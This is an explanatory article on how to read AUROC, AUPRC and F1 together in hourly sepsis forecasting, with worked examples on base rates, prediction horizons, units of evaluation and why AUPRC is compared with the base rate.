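# Reading AUROC, AUPRC and F1 together in sepsis forecasting, and what an AUPRC near the base rate means

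## The forecasting task and the basic measures

Sepsis forecasting uses a statistical or machine-learning model to estimate, from a hospital patient's electronic record, the chance that sepsis will begin within the next few hours. The model typically scores every patient every hour. Only a few of those hours, often 1% or less, fall shortly before sepsis, which makes the usual performance measures hard to interpret. Papers mostly report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) and the F1 score. All three depend on which hours count as correct alarms, and that depends on when researchers consider sepsis to have begun.

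### What sepsis is and when it begins

*The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) defines sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction due to a dysregulated response of the body to infection, which means that the body's response injures its own tissues. The guideline article *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026) estimates that sepsis causes about 13 million deaths a year among about 49 million cases. No test can definitively establish whether a patient has sepsis, and laboratory cultures find a microbe in only 30% to 40% of cases. Researchers who need labels for thousands of past patients therefore infer sepsis from what clinicians measured and ordered.

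The Sepsis-3 criteria require suspected infection and a rise of at least 2 points in the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. In the record, suspected infection appears as a culture followed by an antibiotic within 72 hours, or an antibiotic followed by a culture within 24 hours. The SOFA score grades six organ systems (lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys) from 0 to 4 each. A rise in blood creatinine from 1.0 to 2.5 mg/dL, a sign of failing kidneys, adds 2 points by itself. The rise in SOFA score must occur within a window that can run from 48 hours before the time of suspected infection to 24 hours after it. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, by Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, introduced new variables and cut-offs in October 2025, the score's first update in 30 years.

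Sepsis-3 does not fix the hour of onset. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) point out in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* that researchers variously use the hour of the SOFA rise, the hour of suspected infection, or whichever comes earlier. Suppose a patient has a blood culture at hour 30, antibiotics at hour 32 and a 2-point SOFA rise at hour 36. Sepsis begins at hour 36 if onset is defined by the SOFA rise, and at hour 30 if it is defined by suspected infection. A model that should warn up to six hours ahead is then right to raise the alarm in hours 30 to 35 under the first rule and in hours 24 to 29 under the second, with no overlap between them.

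Cohen and colleagues measured the effect on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Depending on the onset rule, between 867 and 2,178 admissions had sepsis. Their best model reached an AUROC of 0.869 with onset at suspicion and 0.829 with onset at the earlier event. Their weakest model scored 0.844 with onset at suspicion, so comparing AUROCs across onset rules could rank it above the best model. Part of the gap between the best model's two scores comes from patient selection, because the study excluded anyone who became septic within four hours of admission, and an earlier onset time excludes more people. When the study applied the same strict exclusion under every rule, the best model's 0.869 fell to 0.851, which nearly halved the gap.

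Recent studies still define sepsis onset differently. *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (2026) uses the earlier of suspected infection and the SOFA rise, and looks for the rise from 24 hours before suspicion to 12 hours after. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), a study of German intensive-care data, uses the time of the SOFA rise. Because its data lack culture records, it treats at least three days of antibiotics as the sign of infection. These differences may arise because the existing definitions were not designed to specify an exact onset time, as Moor, Rieck and colleagues (2021) observe in *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*.

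Sepsis is forecast in hours because delaying treatment seems to raise the risk of death. In *Time to treatment and mortality during mandated emergency care for sepsis*, Seymour, Gesten and colleagues (2017) followed 49,331 patients at 149 hospitals in New York State. Each additional hour before antibiotics was associated with 4% higher odds of death in hospital. Patients who completed a basic bundle of care (blood cultures, antibiotics and a lactate measurement) at six hours had a mortality about 3 percentage points higher than those who completed it within the first hour. However, the study did not assign the delays at random, and the authors describe considerable controversy over how fast treatment must be. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend antimicrobials ideally within one hour of recognition for septic shock and for probable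 sepsis, and suggest a limit of three hours for possible sepsis without shock. They rate the certainty of the evidence behind these time limits as very low. They also suggest withholding antimicrobials from patients with a low likelihood of infection and no shock, so a false alarm that prompts treatment is also an error.

### The hourly prediction

Ou and Li (2026), in *SepsisLens*, state the task in a form that most hourly models share. At hour *t* the model takes as input only what the record holds up to that hour. It returns a score for the chance that sepsis begins within the horizon, the length of time ahead that counts; they use horizons of 3, 6 and 12 hours. If onset comes at hour τ and the horizon is *h* hours, the correct label at hour *t* is

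positive if *t* < τ ≤ *t* + *h*, and negative otherwise.

If sepsis begins at hour 21 and the horizon is 6 hours, hours 15 to 20 are positive and all earlier hours are negative. Hours from 21 onward are excluded because recognising sepsis after it has begun is not forecasting. Every hour of a patient who never develops sepsis is negative. Each row of data is usually one patient at one hour, called a patient-hour, so even a patient who develops sepsis supplies at most six positive rows at this horizon.

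The sepsis case study in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) covers 6,417,043 patient-hours from 123,413 intensive-care stays, of which 4.6% met the Sepsis-3 criteria. Hospitals also run sepsis prediction models live. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of a widely used model from Epic, a vendor of electronic health records. The model scored every adult patient in a Massachusetts hospital group from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and clinicians could not see the scores during the test.

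### Counting alarms in 100,000 patient-hours

The system raises an alarm by flagging every row whose score reaches a threshold. Suppose a test set has 100,000 rows, one per patient-hour, and 1,000 of them are positive. The base rate, the share of rows that are positive, is 1%. Suppose also that at some threshold a model flags 80% of the positive rows and 10% of the negative ones.

| | Sepsis begins within the horizon | Sepsis does not begin within the horizon | Total |
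|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 true positives | 9,900 false positives | 10,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 false negatives | 89,100 true negatives | 89,300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of positives that the model flags, here 800 / 1,000 = 80%. Medical papers often call it sensitivity. The false positive rate is the share of negatives that the model flags, here 9,900 / 99,000 = 10%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged rows that are positive, here 800 / 10,700, or about 7.5%. The model raises roughly twelve false alarms for every correct one. Accuracy, the share of rows with the right answer, doesn't help here because it is 89.9% for this model and 99% for a system that never raises an alarm.

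Recall and the false positive rate each stay within one column of the table, whereas precision cuts across both, and so it depends on how many rows each column holds. Writing *b* for the base rate, *R* for recall and *F* for the false positive rate,

precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

In Massachusetts, Dutta and colleagues found a recall of 82.4% and a false positive rate of 19.3% at one threshold, counting each hospital visit as one row. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of visits. The formula gives a precision of 11.4%, which is the figure they report. At a base rate of 1%, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of only 4.1%.

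A false positive rate of 10% is, if anything, optimistic. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* reports that, with the threshold set to reach 80% recall, the model raised 0.25 alarms per hour for each patient without sepsis in MIMIC-IV, the American database used to train it, and 0.55 in the Berlin hospital where the researchers then applied it. In a 20-bed unit with no septic patients, a 10% rate means two false alarms an hour, and the Berlin rate means eleven. Silencing each patient's alarm for four hours after it sounded reduced the Berlin figure to 0.14 per patient-hour.

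Choosing the threshold is a separate decision from building the model, and practice varies. Cohen and colleagues chose the threshold that gave 85% recall on their training data, while Ou and Li chose the one with the highest F1 on a validation set. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the choice should rest on medical grounds. Acting at a predicted risk of 10%, for example, means accepting up to nine false positives for each true positive.

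### The ROC curve and the area under it

Lowering the threshold flags more rows, so recall and the false positive rate rise together. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, from the corner where the model flags nothing to the opposite corner where it flags everything. AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive row scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that every positive outscores every negative, and random scores would give 0.5.

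A five-row example shows why the area under the ROC curve equals the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. Suppose two positives score 0.9 and 0.4, and three negatives score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The positive at 0.9 outscores all three negatives and the positive at 0.4 outscores two, so the positive scores higher in 5 of the 6 pairs, or 0.83. As the threshold drops past each row, the curve rises by 1/2 for a positive and moves right by 1/3 for a negative. Its height is 1/2 when it passes the negative at 0.6, because only one of the two positives scores higher, and 1 when it passes the other two negatives. The area is therefore (1/2 + 1 + 1) / 3, which is also 0.83. The two results agree because each negative adds a strip whose height is the share of positives that outscore it, and the average of those shares is the share of all pairs in which the positive scores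 higher.

The table above gives one point on an ROC curve, with a false positive rate of 0.10 and a recall of 0.80. If straight lines join that point to the curve's two endpoints, the area under them is 0.85. A model can therefore have an AUROC that would be presented as good in most papers even though more than nine in ten of its alarms are false.

The base rate appears nowhere in this definition. AUROC depends on how the scores of positives are distributed and how the scores of negatives are distributed, and not on how many rows of either there are. Keep the 1,000 positives, keep the threshold, and add or remove negatives at random, so that 10% of them always score above it:

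| Negatives | Base rate | False alarms | True alarms | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 100 | 800 | 88.9% | 0.85 |
| 9,000 | 10% | 900 | 800 | 47.1% | 0.85 |
| 99,000 | 1% | 9,900 | 800 | 7.5% | 0.85 |
| 990,000 | 0.1% | 99,000 | 800 | 0.8% | 0.85 |

Precision falls by a factor of about 110 from the top row to the bottom one while the ROC curve does not move. (In a real sample the estimate of AUROC would wobble a little as the rows change, but in no particular direction.)

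Authors often shorten this to say that AUROC is independent of prevalence. The condition about the score distribution matters, though, because when the number of negatives changes in hospitals, the kind of negatives usually changes too. In the Massachusetts data, the Epic model had an AUROC of 0.89 over all visits but only 0.75 among patients later admitted from the emergency department. About two thirds of all visits ended in discharge from the emergency department. Few of those patients had sepsis, and they were probably easy to score low. The German study gives a cleaner comparison because the model and the positive hours stayed the same. The researchers cut short the records of non-septic patients so that they ended at times comparable to the onset times of septic patients. This lowered AUROC by 0.06 on the American test data, most likely because it removed many calm hours before discharge.

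### Ranking and calibration

AUROC uses only the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with a model for ovarian cancer. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 leaves AUROC unchanged, although clinicians using the model would then advise against advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk. In a sepsis model, the same change would lower one hour's score from 0.30 to 0.003 and another's from 0.10 to 0.001, and the riskier hour would still rank higher. The system would raise the same alarms if the alarm threshold were also divided by 100, but it might raise none if the threshold stayed the same.

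Dividing the scores by 100 destroys calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, sepsis follows within the horizon in about 5 of every 100 patient-hours that score 5%. A model can have good calibration or good ranking without the other. If the base rate is 1% and a model gives every patient-hour a score of 1%, its scores match the observed frequency perfectly, but its AUROC is 0.5 because all the scores are the same. The Epic model ranks visits well, but Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. A threshold based on medical grounds, such as acting at a 10% risk, requires calibrated scores, and AUROC does not measure calibration.

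Like AUROC, AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores, yet for the same model on the same hospital visits, Dutta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.89 and an AUPRC of 0.24. How should a reader interpret AUROC, AUPRC and F1 together when positives make up at most 1% of the rows? And does an AUPRC close to the base rate mean the model ranks patients little better than chance?

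## How the horizon and the unit of evaluation set the base rate

Reading AUROC, AUPRC and F1 together requires knowing the base rate, as does interpreting an AUPRC close to it. For example, a precision of 10% is poor if 8% of rows are positive and impressive if 0.1% are. In sepsis forecasting, the base rate depends partly on the patients and partly on researchers' choices: how many hours before onset count as positive, whether each row is an hour or a whole stay, and which hours and patients enter the test set. The 10,000 stays in the next example have a base rate of 5% if each stay is one row, but less than 0.1% if each hour is a row and the horizon is one hour.

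### Counting positive hours

Take 10,000 intensive-care stays with 60 eligible hours each, and suppose that sepsis develops in 5% of them. That makes 500 onsets in 600,000 patient-hours. With a horizon of *h* hours, each onset supplies at most *h* positive rows, so the base rate is at most

(share of stays with sepsis × *h*) / (average eligible hours per stay).

| Horizon | Positive hours, at most | Base rate, at most | Precision at 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate |
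|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 500 | 0.08% | 0.7% |
| 6 hours | 3,000 | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| 12 hours | 6,000 | 1% | 7.5% |
| 24 hours | 12,000 | 2% | 14.0% |

These are upper limits because a patient whose sepsis begins four hours into the record has only four earlier hours to label, however long the horizon.

The sepsis cohort in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* is close to this example. It contains 123,413 stays, averaging 52 hours each, from eICU, a database of American intensive-care units. The study reports that 4.6% of stays (5,638) were septic, but its models predicted every hour whether sepsis would begin within the next six. If only the six hours before each onset are labelled positive, at most 33,828 of the 6,417,043 hourly rows are positive, or 0.53%. Labelling another six hours after onset as positive would roughly double that share. The 4.6%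 figure is almost nine times the 0.53% base rate, so it is too high a baseline for judging hourly precision.

The base rate depends as much on length of stay as on the share of patients who develop sepsis. *Improving Early Sepsis Prediction with Multi Modal Learning* (2021) used 49,168 patients from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. Only 4.05% of them developed sepsis, a smaller share than in the eICU cohort, but patients had an average of about 21 hours of data, compared with 52 in eICU. An hour counted as positive if onset came zero to six hours later, which allows up to seven positive hours per septic patient and a base rate of up to about 1.4%, more than twice the eICU figure.

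### What a shorter horizon does to the scores

Shortening the horizon leaves only the positive hours closest to onset, when the signs of illness are strongest, and this can raise AUROC. It also leaves fewer positive hours, which lowers precision and AUPRC even if the ROC curve stays the same. In the last column of the table, which holds the point on the ROC curve fixed, precision falls from 3.9% with a six-hour horizon to 0.7% with a one-hour horizon. To get back to 3.9% while still catching 80% of positive hours, the model would have to cut its false positive rate from 10% to about 1.7%.

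The improvement measured near onset is much smaller than that. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, the study of German intensive-care data, took models trained for a six-hour horizon and tested them at other horizons by relabelling the hours, without retraining. On the MIMIC-IV test data, AUROC rose from 0.84 at six hours to 0.87 at one hour. If the scores of positive and negative hours both follow bell curves of equal width, this rise means that the false positive rate at 80% recall falls from about 29% to about 23%. In the example of 10,000 stays, precision would still drop from 1.4% to 0.3%. Shortening the horizon alone can therefore raise a model's AUROC while lowering its AUPRC.

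Relabelling also changes which alarms count as correct. An alarm five hours before onset is correct with a six-hour horizon but false with a one-hour horizon. In the example, shortening the horizon from six hours to one turns 2,500 positive hours into negatives. These are only 0.4% of all negatives, so they hardly affect AUROC. But they are probably among the highest-scoring negatives, and false alarms at the top of the ranking reduce precision most.

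The researchers also tested horizons of up to 100 hours as a kind of negative control. They doubt that an alarm more than about 12 hours ahead would lead to any specific treatment, and a model that still does well days before onset may be detecting general ill health. At long horizons, AUROC fell towards 0.5 in Berlin but stayed high on MIMIC-IV. The researchers suspect the high values reflect patterns particular to the training data. AUPRC would be a poor guide here because a longer horizon adds positives, which raises AUPRC even for random scores. To compare horizons, they therefore also reported precision and AUPRC divided by the base rate at each horizon, a ratio known as lift, as well as recall at the threshold where precision is twice the base rate.

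### Three ways to score one model

The main subject of the Berlin study is what happens when researchers keep the model and the patients and change only the way they pick rows. The team took a neural network trained on 67,056 MIMIC-IV stays and applied it to 40,132 stays in eight intensive-care units at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Sepsis developed in 5.6% of the American stays and 10.3% of the German ones. The team then evaluated the model in three ways:

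- Continuous evaluation uses every hour before onset, with the hourly labels defined earlier. This is prediction-level evaluation.
- Peak-score evaluation uses one row per stay, with the highest score the patient reached before onset.
- Fixed-horizon evaluation also uses one row per stay, with the score at a set distance before onset, such as six hours.

In fixed-horizon evaluation, the "horizon" is a single moment rather than a span of time, so lengthening it adds no positives. Both methods with one row per stay are forms of patient-level evaluation, and their base rate is the share of septic stays. In continuous evaluation, the base rate depends on the horizon. Here it also depends on weights, because the researchers weighted the rows to compensate for differences in length of stay. An hour in a short stay therefore counts for more than an hour in a long one, and the effective base rate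 is the weighted share of hours labeled positive.

With continuous evaluation and a six-hour horizon, AUROC was 0.67 in Berlin (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.68), compared with 0.84 on MIMIC-IV (0.83 to 0.85). Berlin's higher share of septic patients cannot by itself explain the drop, because AUROC does not depend on the base rate. The researchers point to differences in patients, record-keeping, the timing of laboratory tests and the definition of sepsis.

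The record of a patient without sepsis can run until discharge or the seventh day, whichever comes first. The researchers can instead use onset matching, which ends the record at the onset time of a randomly paired septic patient. Onset matching affected the three methods very differently.

| Evaluation | AUROC in Berlin, no matching | Change with matching, MIMIC-IV | Change with matching, Berlin |
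|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, 6 hours | 0.67 | −0.06 | minimal |
| Fixed horizon, 6 hours | 0.61 | −0.14 | minimal |
| Peak score | similar to continuous | +0.04 | +0.08 |

Without matching, fixed-horizon evaluation compares septic patients six hours before onset with other patients in the calm hours before discharge, which explains why matching lowered the model's score by 0.14 on MIMIC-IV. At one hour before onset, fixed-horizon evaluation gave an AUROC of 0.92 on MIMIC-IV, while continuous evaluation gave 0.87 for the same model and data.

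Using each patient's peak score also makes AUROC depend on how long the records are. Suppose a model with no skill assigns a random number to every hour. If a septic patient has *n* hours before onset and a patient without sepsis has *m* hours in total, the highest number is equally likely to fall in any of those hours, so it belongs to the septic patient with probability *n* / (*n* + *m*). With 24 hours for the septic patient and 72 for the other, the expected AUROC is 0.25, and with the lengths reversed it is 0.75. Real scores change slowly from hour to hour, so the distortion is smaller in practice. In the Berlin data, patients without sepsis tended to have longer records, and equalising the lengths raised AUROC by 0.08.

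The researchers conclude that continuous evaluation without matching best reflects how a hospital would use such a model, because staff monitor every patient until discharge and do not know who will become septic. Fixed-horizon evaluation requires knowing who will become septic and when, but nobody at the bedside can tell that onset is six hours away. *Predicting sepsis in multi-site, multi-national intensive care cohorts using deep learning* (2021) had raised a similar concern that most earlier studies measured how early a model could have predicted sepsis in patients already known to have developed it, which left it unclear how the models would perform in real-time monitoring.

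In Berlin, switching from continuous to fixed-horizon evaluation lowered AUROC by 0.06, a smaller drop than the 0.17 seen when the model was moved there from MIMIC-IV.

### Scoring patients or scoring predictions

Changing the unit of evaluation can change the base rate severalfold, even when the horizon and hospital stay the same. In *Rare Event Early Detection*, Jin, Stewart and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of severely injured patients from MIMIC-III, in which 535 of 1,570 admissions (34%) involved sepsis. Their task is to predict each morning, from the night's vital signs, whether sepsis will begin in the next 24 hours. For a septic patient, only the last night before onset is positive, and each earlier night is negative. After they dropped nights with missing data, 440 of the remaining 8,759 patient-nights (5.0%) were positive. A precision of 30% would therefore be six times the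 base rate for patient-nights, but below the base rate for admissions.

Changing the unit of evaluation can also change AUROC, sometimes by a lot. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the Epic model on 31,951 hospitalisations in three hospitals around Boston. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 (3.3%) of them. The patient-level analysis used one score per hospitalisation. For each hour of a stay, the prediction-level analysis used the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight.

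| | Patient level | Prediction level |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Precision at a score of 25 or more | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alarms per true alarm | 6 | 24 |

Patient-level precision is the share of flagged patients who go on to develop sepsis, and prediction-level precision is the share of alarms followed by sepsis within eight hours. A nurse deciding whether to act on an alarm needs the prediction-level figure. It is lower partly because a patient who triggers alarms for two days and then becomes septic counts as one success at the patient level, while most of those alarms count as false at the prediction level because they came more than eight hours before sepsis.

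Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient-level AUROC is also biased upwards. For septic patients they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. This leaves out any false alarm earlier in a septic patient's stay. Patients without sepsis also stayed a median of only 4.7 hours, so most had little time to produce a false alarm. In a population with long stays, the same rule would lower the AUROC, because patients without sepsis would have far more than eight hours to reach a high score. The bias therefore depends on how long patients stay, which may be why using peak scores did not appear to improve the results in Berlin.

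The researchers calculated the prediction-level AUROC of 0.62 by averaging separate AUROCs for each hour since admission, so they never compared a patient in hour 3 with one in hour 60. Of the septic patients, 72% became septic within 12 hours of admission, and the model's alarms were also concentrated early. In the first two hours, 13.6% of predictions reached the threshold, compared with at most 2.9% later. An AUROC pooled over all hours would have reflected this match in timing and would probably have been higher.

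Other tests of the same model found smaller gaps. Tuttle and colleagues cite a validation in four hospital systems, using a 12-hour horizon, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 per hospitalisation and 0.75 to 0.85 per prediction. They also cite a test of a locally trained version, with AUROCs of 0.89 per hospitalisation and 0.84 per prediction. The AUROC per prediction is lower in all of these, but not by a fixed amount.

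Their last analysis simulated hospitals that mute the alarm for eight hours after it sounds. AUROC then fell to 0.53, close to chance. The researchers think this is probably because patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, and the muting then hides the alarms nearer to onset.

### Lead time across studies

A single model's AUROC tends to rise as sepsis onset approaches, but published studies taken together do not show this. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) combined the AUROCs of 34 studies and grouped them by how far ahead each model predicted.

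| Lead time | Studies | Pooled AUROC | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 hours | 8 | 0.894 | 0.829 to 0.936 | 0.629 to 0.977 |
| More than 4 hours | 22 | 0.926 | 0.897 to 0.948 | 0.685 to 0.986 |
| Unclear | 4 | 0.858 | 0.581 to 0.964 | 0.183 to 0.994 |

The confidence interval shows the uncertainty in the average AUROC. The prediction interval is more useful to a hospital because it estimates where a comparable model's AUROC would fall in a new setting. For both main groups, the prediction interval runs from mediocre to nearly perfect. Lee and colleagues chose the four-hour boundary after planning the review. They call the comparison exploratory and conclude that it does not show either lead time to be better.

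This result conflicts little with the one from Berlin, because the Berlin researchers changed only the horizon, whereas the meta-analysis compares different models tested on different patients. One study with a three-hour lead time, a prospective trial with 304 patients, reported an AUROC of 0.80. Another, with a 12-hour lead time, reported 0.982 from a retrospective analysis of MIMIC-III. The difference in lead time is unlikely to be the best explanation for that gap. Several studies also reused the same public databases. When Lee and colleagues kept only one study per database, the overall pooled AUROC rose from 0.913 to 0.923 and the prediction interval narrowed only slightly.

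Reported base rates ranged from 0.15% to 50% across studies. A model with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate would have a precision of 1.2% at a base rate of 0.15% and 89% at a base rate of 50%. Pooling AUROC across such studies is at least arithmetically sensible, but an average of their precisions or AUPRCs would mean very little.

### Which hours are eligible

Sepsis often begins before a patient reaches intensive care, leaving nothing to forecast, or soon after, leaving too little data to forecast from. Removing these cases lowers the base rate. *UnfoldML* (2022) began with 52,902 adults in MIMIC-III, of whom 20,009 (38%) had sepsis. After it excluded stays shorter than six hours and patients who became septic in their first six hours, 34,475 patients remained, of whom 2,370 (6.9%) had sepsis. In *Improving Early Sepsis Prediction with Multi Modal Learning*, similar exclusions reduced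 the number of septic patients from 12,210 to 1,991.

The choice of negative hours also matters. The same 2021 study took its negatives only from patients who never developed sepsis, so an hour 10 hours before onset is neither positive nor negative and is left out. Such hours are probably hard to tell from positive ones, so excluding them makes the task easier than the one a live system faces.

The hours after clinicians begin to suspect sepsis but before the patient meets the formal criteria are also doubtful. Forecasts in these hours count as early, although staff may learn nothing new from them. Many models also use orders for tests and drugs as inputs, so their predictions can reflect the clinicians' existing suspicion. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the size of this effect. They tested the first version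 of the Epic model on 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They counted orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests as signs of suspicion. In 85% of septic hospitalisations, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
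| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model in the last row has no useful ranking. Its precision of 5% is about what the hospital would get by flagging patients at random. Among the individual signs, blood cultures mattered most. AUROC was 0.53 for predictions made before a culture order, compared with 0.61 for those made before an order for fluids.

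Some of the fall may have other causes. Kamran and colleagues note that the records held significantly fewer orders at the first sign of treatment than later, so the model had less information. They also used the highest score from each hospitalisation. Septic patients met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. The longer records of patients without sepsis gave them more chances of a high score, which would lower AUROC, as in Berlin, possibly below 0.5. The result is strong evidence that the 0.87 depended on late predictions, but weaker evidence that the model had no predictive value before treatment.

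### Case-control sampling and the conversion of precision

Researchers sometimes discard some negatives to save computing time and give a model more balanced data. In case-control sampling, they keep all or most septic patients and only some of the others. In the eICU test data of Ou and Li, 20% of stays are septic, compared with 4.6% in the larger cohort from the same database. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026) samples both patients and hours. It keeps all 2,506 eligible septic stays and 4,000 of the others, then takes every positive hour and at most 20 negative hours per stay. With a 12-hour horizon, about 19% of the rows would be positive if every stay supplied its full quota. The inflated base rate does little harm to the study's comparison of ways to split data between training and testing, but precision measured on this sample would greatly overstate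 precision on a hospital ward.

If the sampling is random, a reader can correct for it. Dividing true alarms by false alarms gives the odds that an alarm is right, and these odds split into a part that depends on the base rate and a part that depends on the model:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [*R* / *F*],

where *p* is precision, *b* the base rate, *R* recall and *F* the false positive rate. Random sampling of negatives leaves *R* and *F* alone. Suppose a paper reports a precision of 50% at a base rate of 20%. The odds of a correct alarm are 1, and the odds of a positive row are 20 to 80, or 0.25, so *R* / *F* must be 4. At a base rate of 1%, the odds of a positive row are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 4 gives 4 to 99, which is a precision of 4 / 103, or 3.9%. The model has not changed, but where one alarm in two was right, now about one in 26 is.

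| Base rate | Precision of the same model |
|---|---|
| 20% | 50% |
| 4.6% | 16% |
| 1% | 3.9% |
| 0.5% | 2.0% |

The conversion fails if the two populations differ in more than the number of negatives. For example, a cap of 20 negative hours per stay gives short stays more weight than they have on a ward, which can also shift the false positive rate and AUROC. The age groups reported by Tuttle and colleagues show how large the error can be. Among patients over 69, sepsis occurred in 7.0% of hospitalisations, and the patient-level precision was 13.7%. Converting that precision to the 0.7% base rate of patients under 34 gives about 1.5%. The actual precision in the younger group was 22.9%, because the model flagged only 0.8% of younger patients without sepsis, compared with 32.2% in the older group.

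## What AUPRC measures and what a random ranking scores

The odds formula converts precision from one base rate to another at a single threshold. Applying it at every threshold gives a model's whole precision-recall curve at the new base rate. Williams (2020) writes in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* that this possibility seems not to be well known. AUPRC averages precision along that curve, so it also changes with the base rate, and it means little without the score a model with no skill would get on the same rows. That score is usually taken to be the base rate, which is nearly exact for a test set with 1,000 positives among 100,000 rows but too low by almost half for one with 10 among 10,000.

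### Average precision by hand

Suppose a model ranks ten patient-hours from the highest score to the lowest, and the two positive hours come first and fifth. Lowering the threshold one row at a time gives these values:

| Rows flagged | Row just added | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | negative | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | negative | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | negative | 50% | 25% |
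| 5 | positive | 100% | 40% |
| 6 | negative | 100% | 33% |
| 7 | negative | 100% | 29% |
| 8 | negative | 100% | 25% |
| 9 | negative | 100% | 22% |
| 10 | negative | 100% | 20% |

The precision-recall curve plots precision (the last column) against recall (the column before it). Precision falls each time the model flags a negative and rises each time it flags a positive, so the curve has a sawtooth shape. It always ends at the base rate, here 20%, because by then the model has flagged everything.

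Average precision, the usual estimate of AUPRC, is the mean of the precision at the rank of each positive, which here is (1.00 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.70. *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve* (Boyd, Eng and Page, 2013) describes AUPRC in a way that suits alarms, as the expected share of flagged rows that are positive when the threshold is set at the score of a randomly chosen positive.

Mistakes near the top of the list lower average precision the most. Swapping the first and second rows lowers it from 0.70 to 0.45, while swapping the fifth and sixth lowers it only to 0.67. Either swap lowers AUROC from 0.81 to 0.75, because each reverses one of the 16 positive-negative pairs. *Resolving power* (Beam, 2023) points out the same contrast, and researchers disagree about whether it makes AUPRC the better measure for rare outcomes.

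### Why software packages disagree

Average precision treats the precision-recall curve as a series of steps. Some programs instead join the points with straight lines, as they would on an ROC curve. When many rows share a score, the curve has only a few, widely spaced points, and a straight line between them can be badly wrong.

Suppose the model gives the top row a high score and the other nine rows one identical low score. It can flag either one row, with 50% recall and 100% precision, or all ten, with 100% recall and 20% precision. A hospital that wanted 75% recall would have to flag a random half of the nine tied rows. On average that adds half a positive and four negatives, so 1.5 of 5.5 flagged rows are positive, a precision of 27%. A straight line between the two points would give 60% precision at the same recall, so the correct path is a curve that lies well below the line. *The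 Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives the formula for this curve, in which false positives increase in proportion to true positives. In this example the area is 0.80 with the straight line, 0.67 with the curve and 0.60 with steps.

In the extreme case, a model gives every row the same score, and its curve has only one real point, at 100% recall and a precision equal to the base rate. With a base rate of 1%, average precision is 0.01, but drawing a straight line to that point from zero recall and 100% precision gives an area of 0.505. Ties are normal in sepsis forecasting. If a score uses whole points from 0 to 100, it has at most 101 values, so most of 100,000 patient-hours must be tied with others.

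Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, tested ten tools that they estimate were used in more than 3,000 published studies. For one classifier that sorted blood cells with only a yes or no, the tools returned six different AUPRCs, from 0.416 to 0.684. Straight-line interpolation generally gave the highest values and average precision the lowest. Some tools also started every curve at 100% precision, and one ranked tied rows by their order in the input file. In a competition to predict a complication of pregnancy, one of the 13 teams could place anywhere from first to last depending on the tool and settings used. Most of the tools agreed on AUROC. Scikit-learn, a popular Python library, can compute either average precision or the straight-line area, so readers can't tell which one a paper reports from the library's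 name alone.

### The chance level

If a model assigns scores at random, the rows above any threshold are a random sample of all rows. The expected share of positives among them is the base rate *b*, however many rows the model flags. The formula from the first section gives the same result, because a random model's recall *R* equals its false positive rate *F*, which makes precision equal to *b*. The expected precision-recall curve is therefore a horizontal line at height *b*, and the area under it is *b*.

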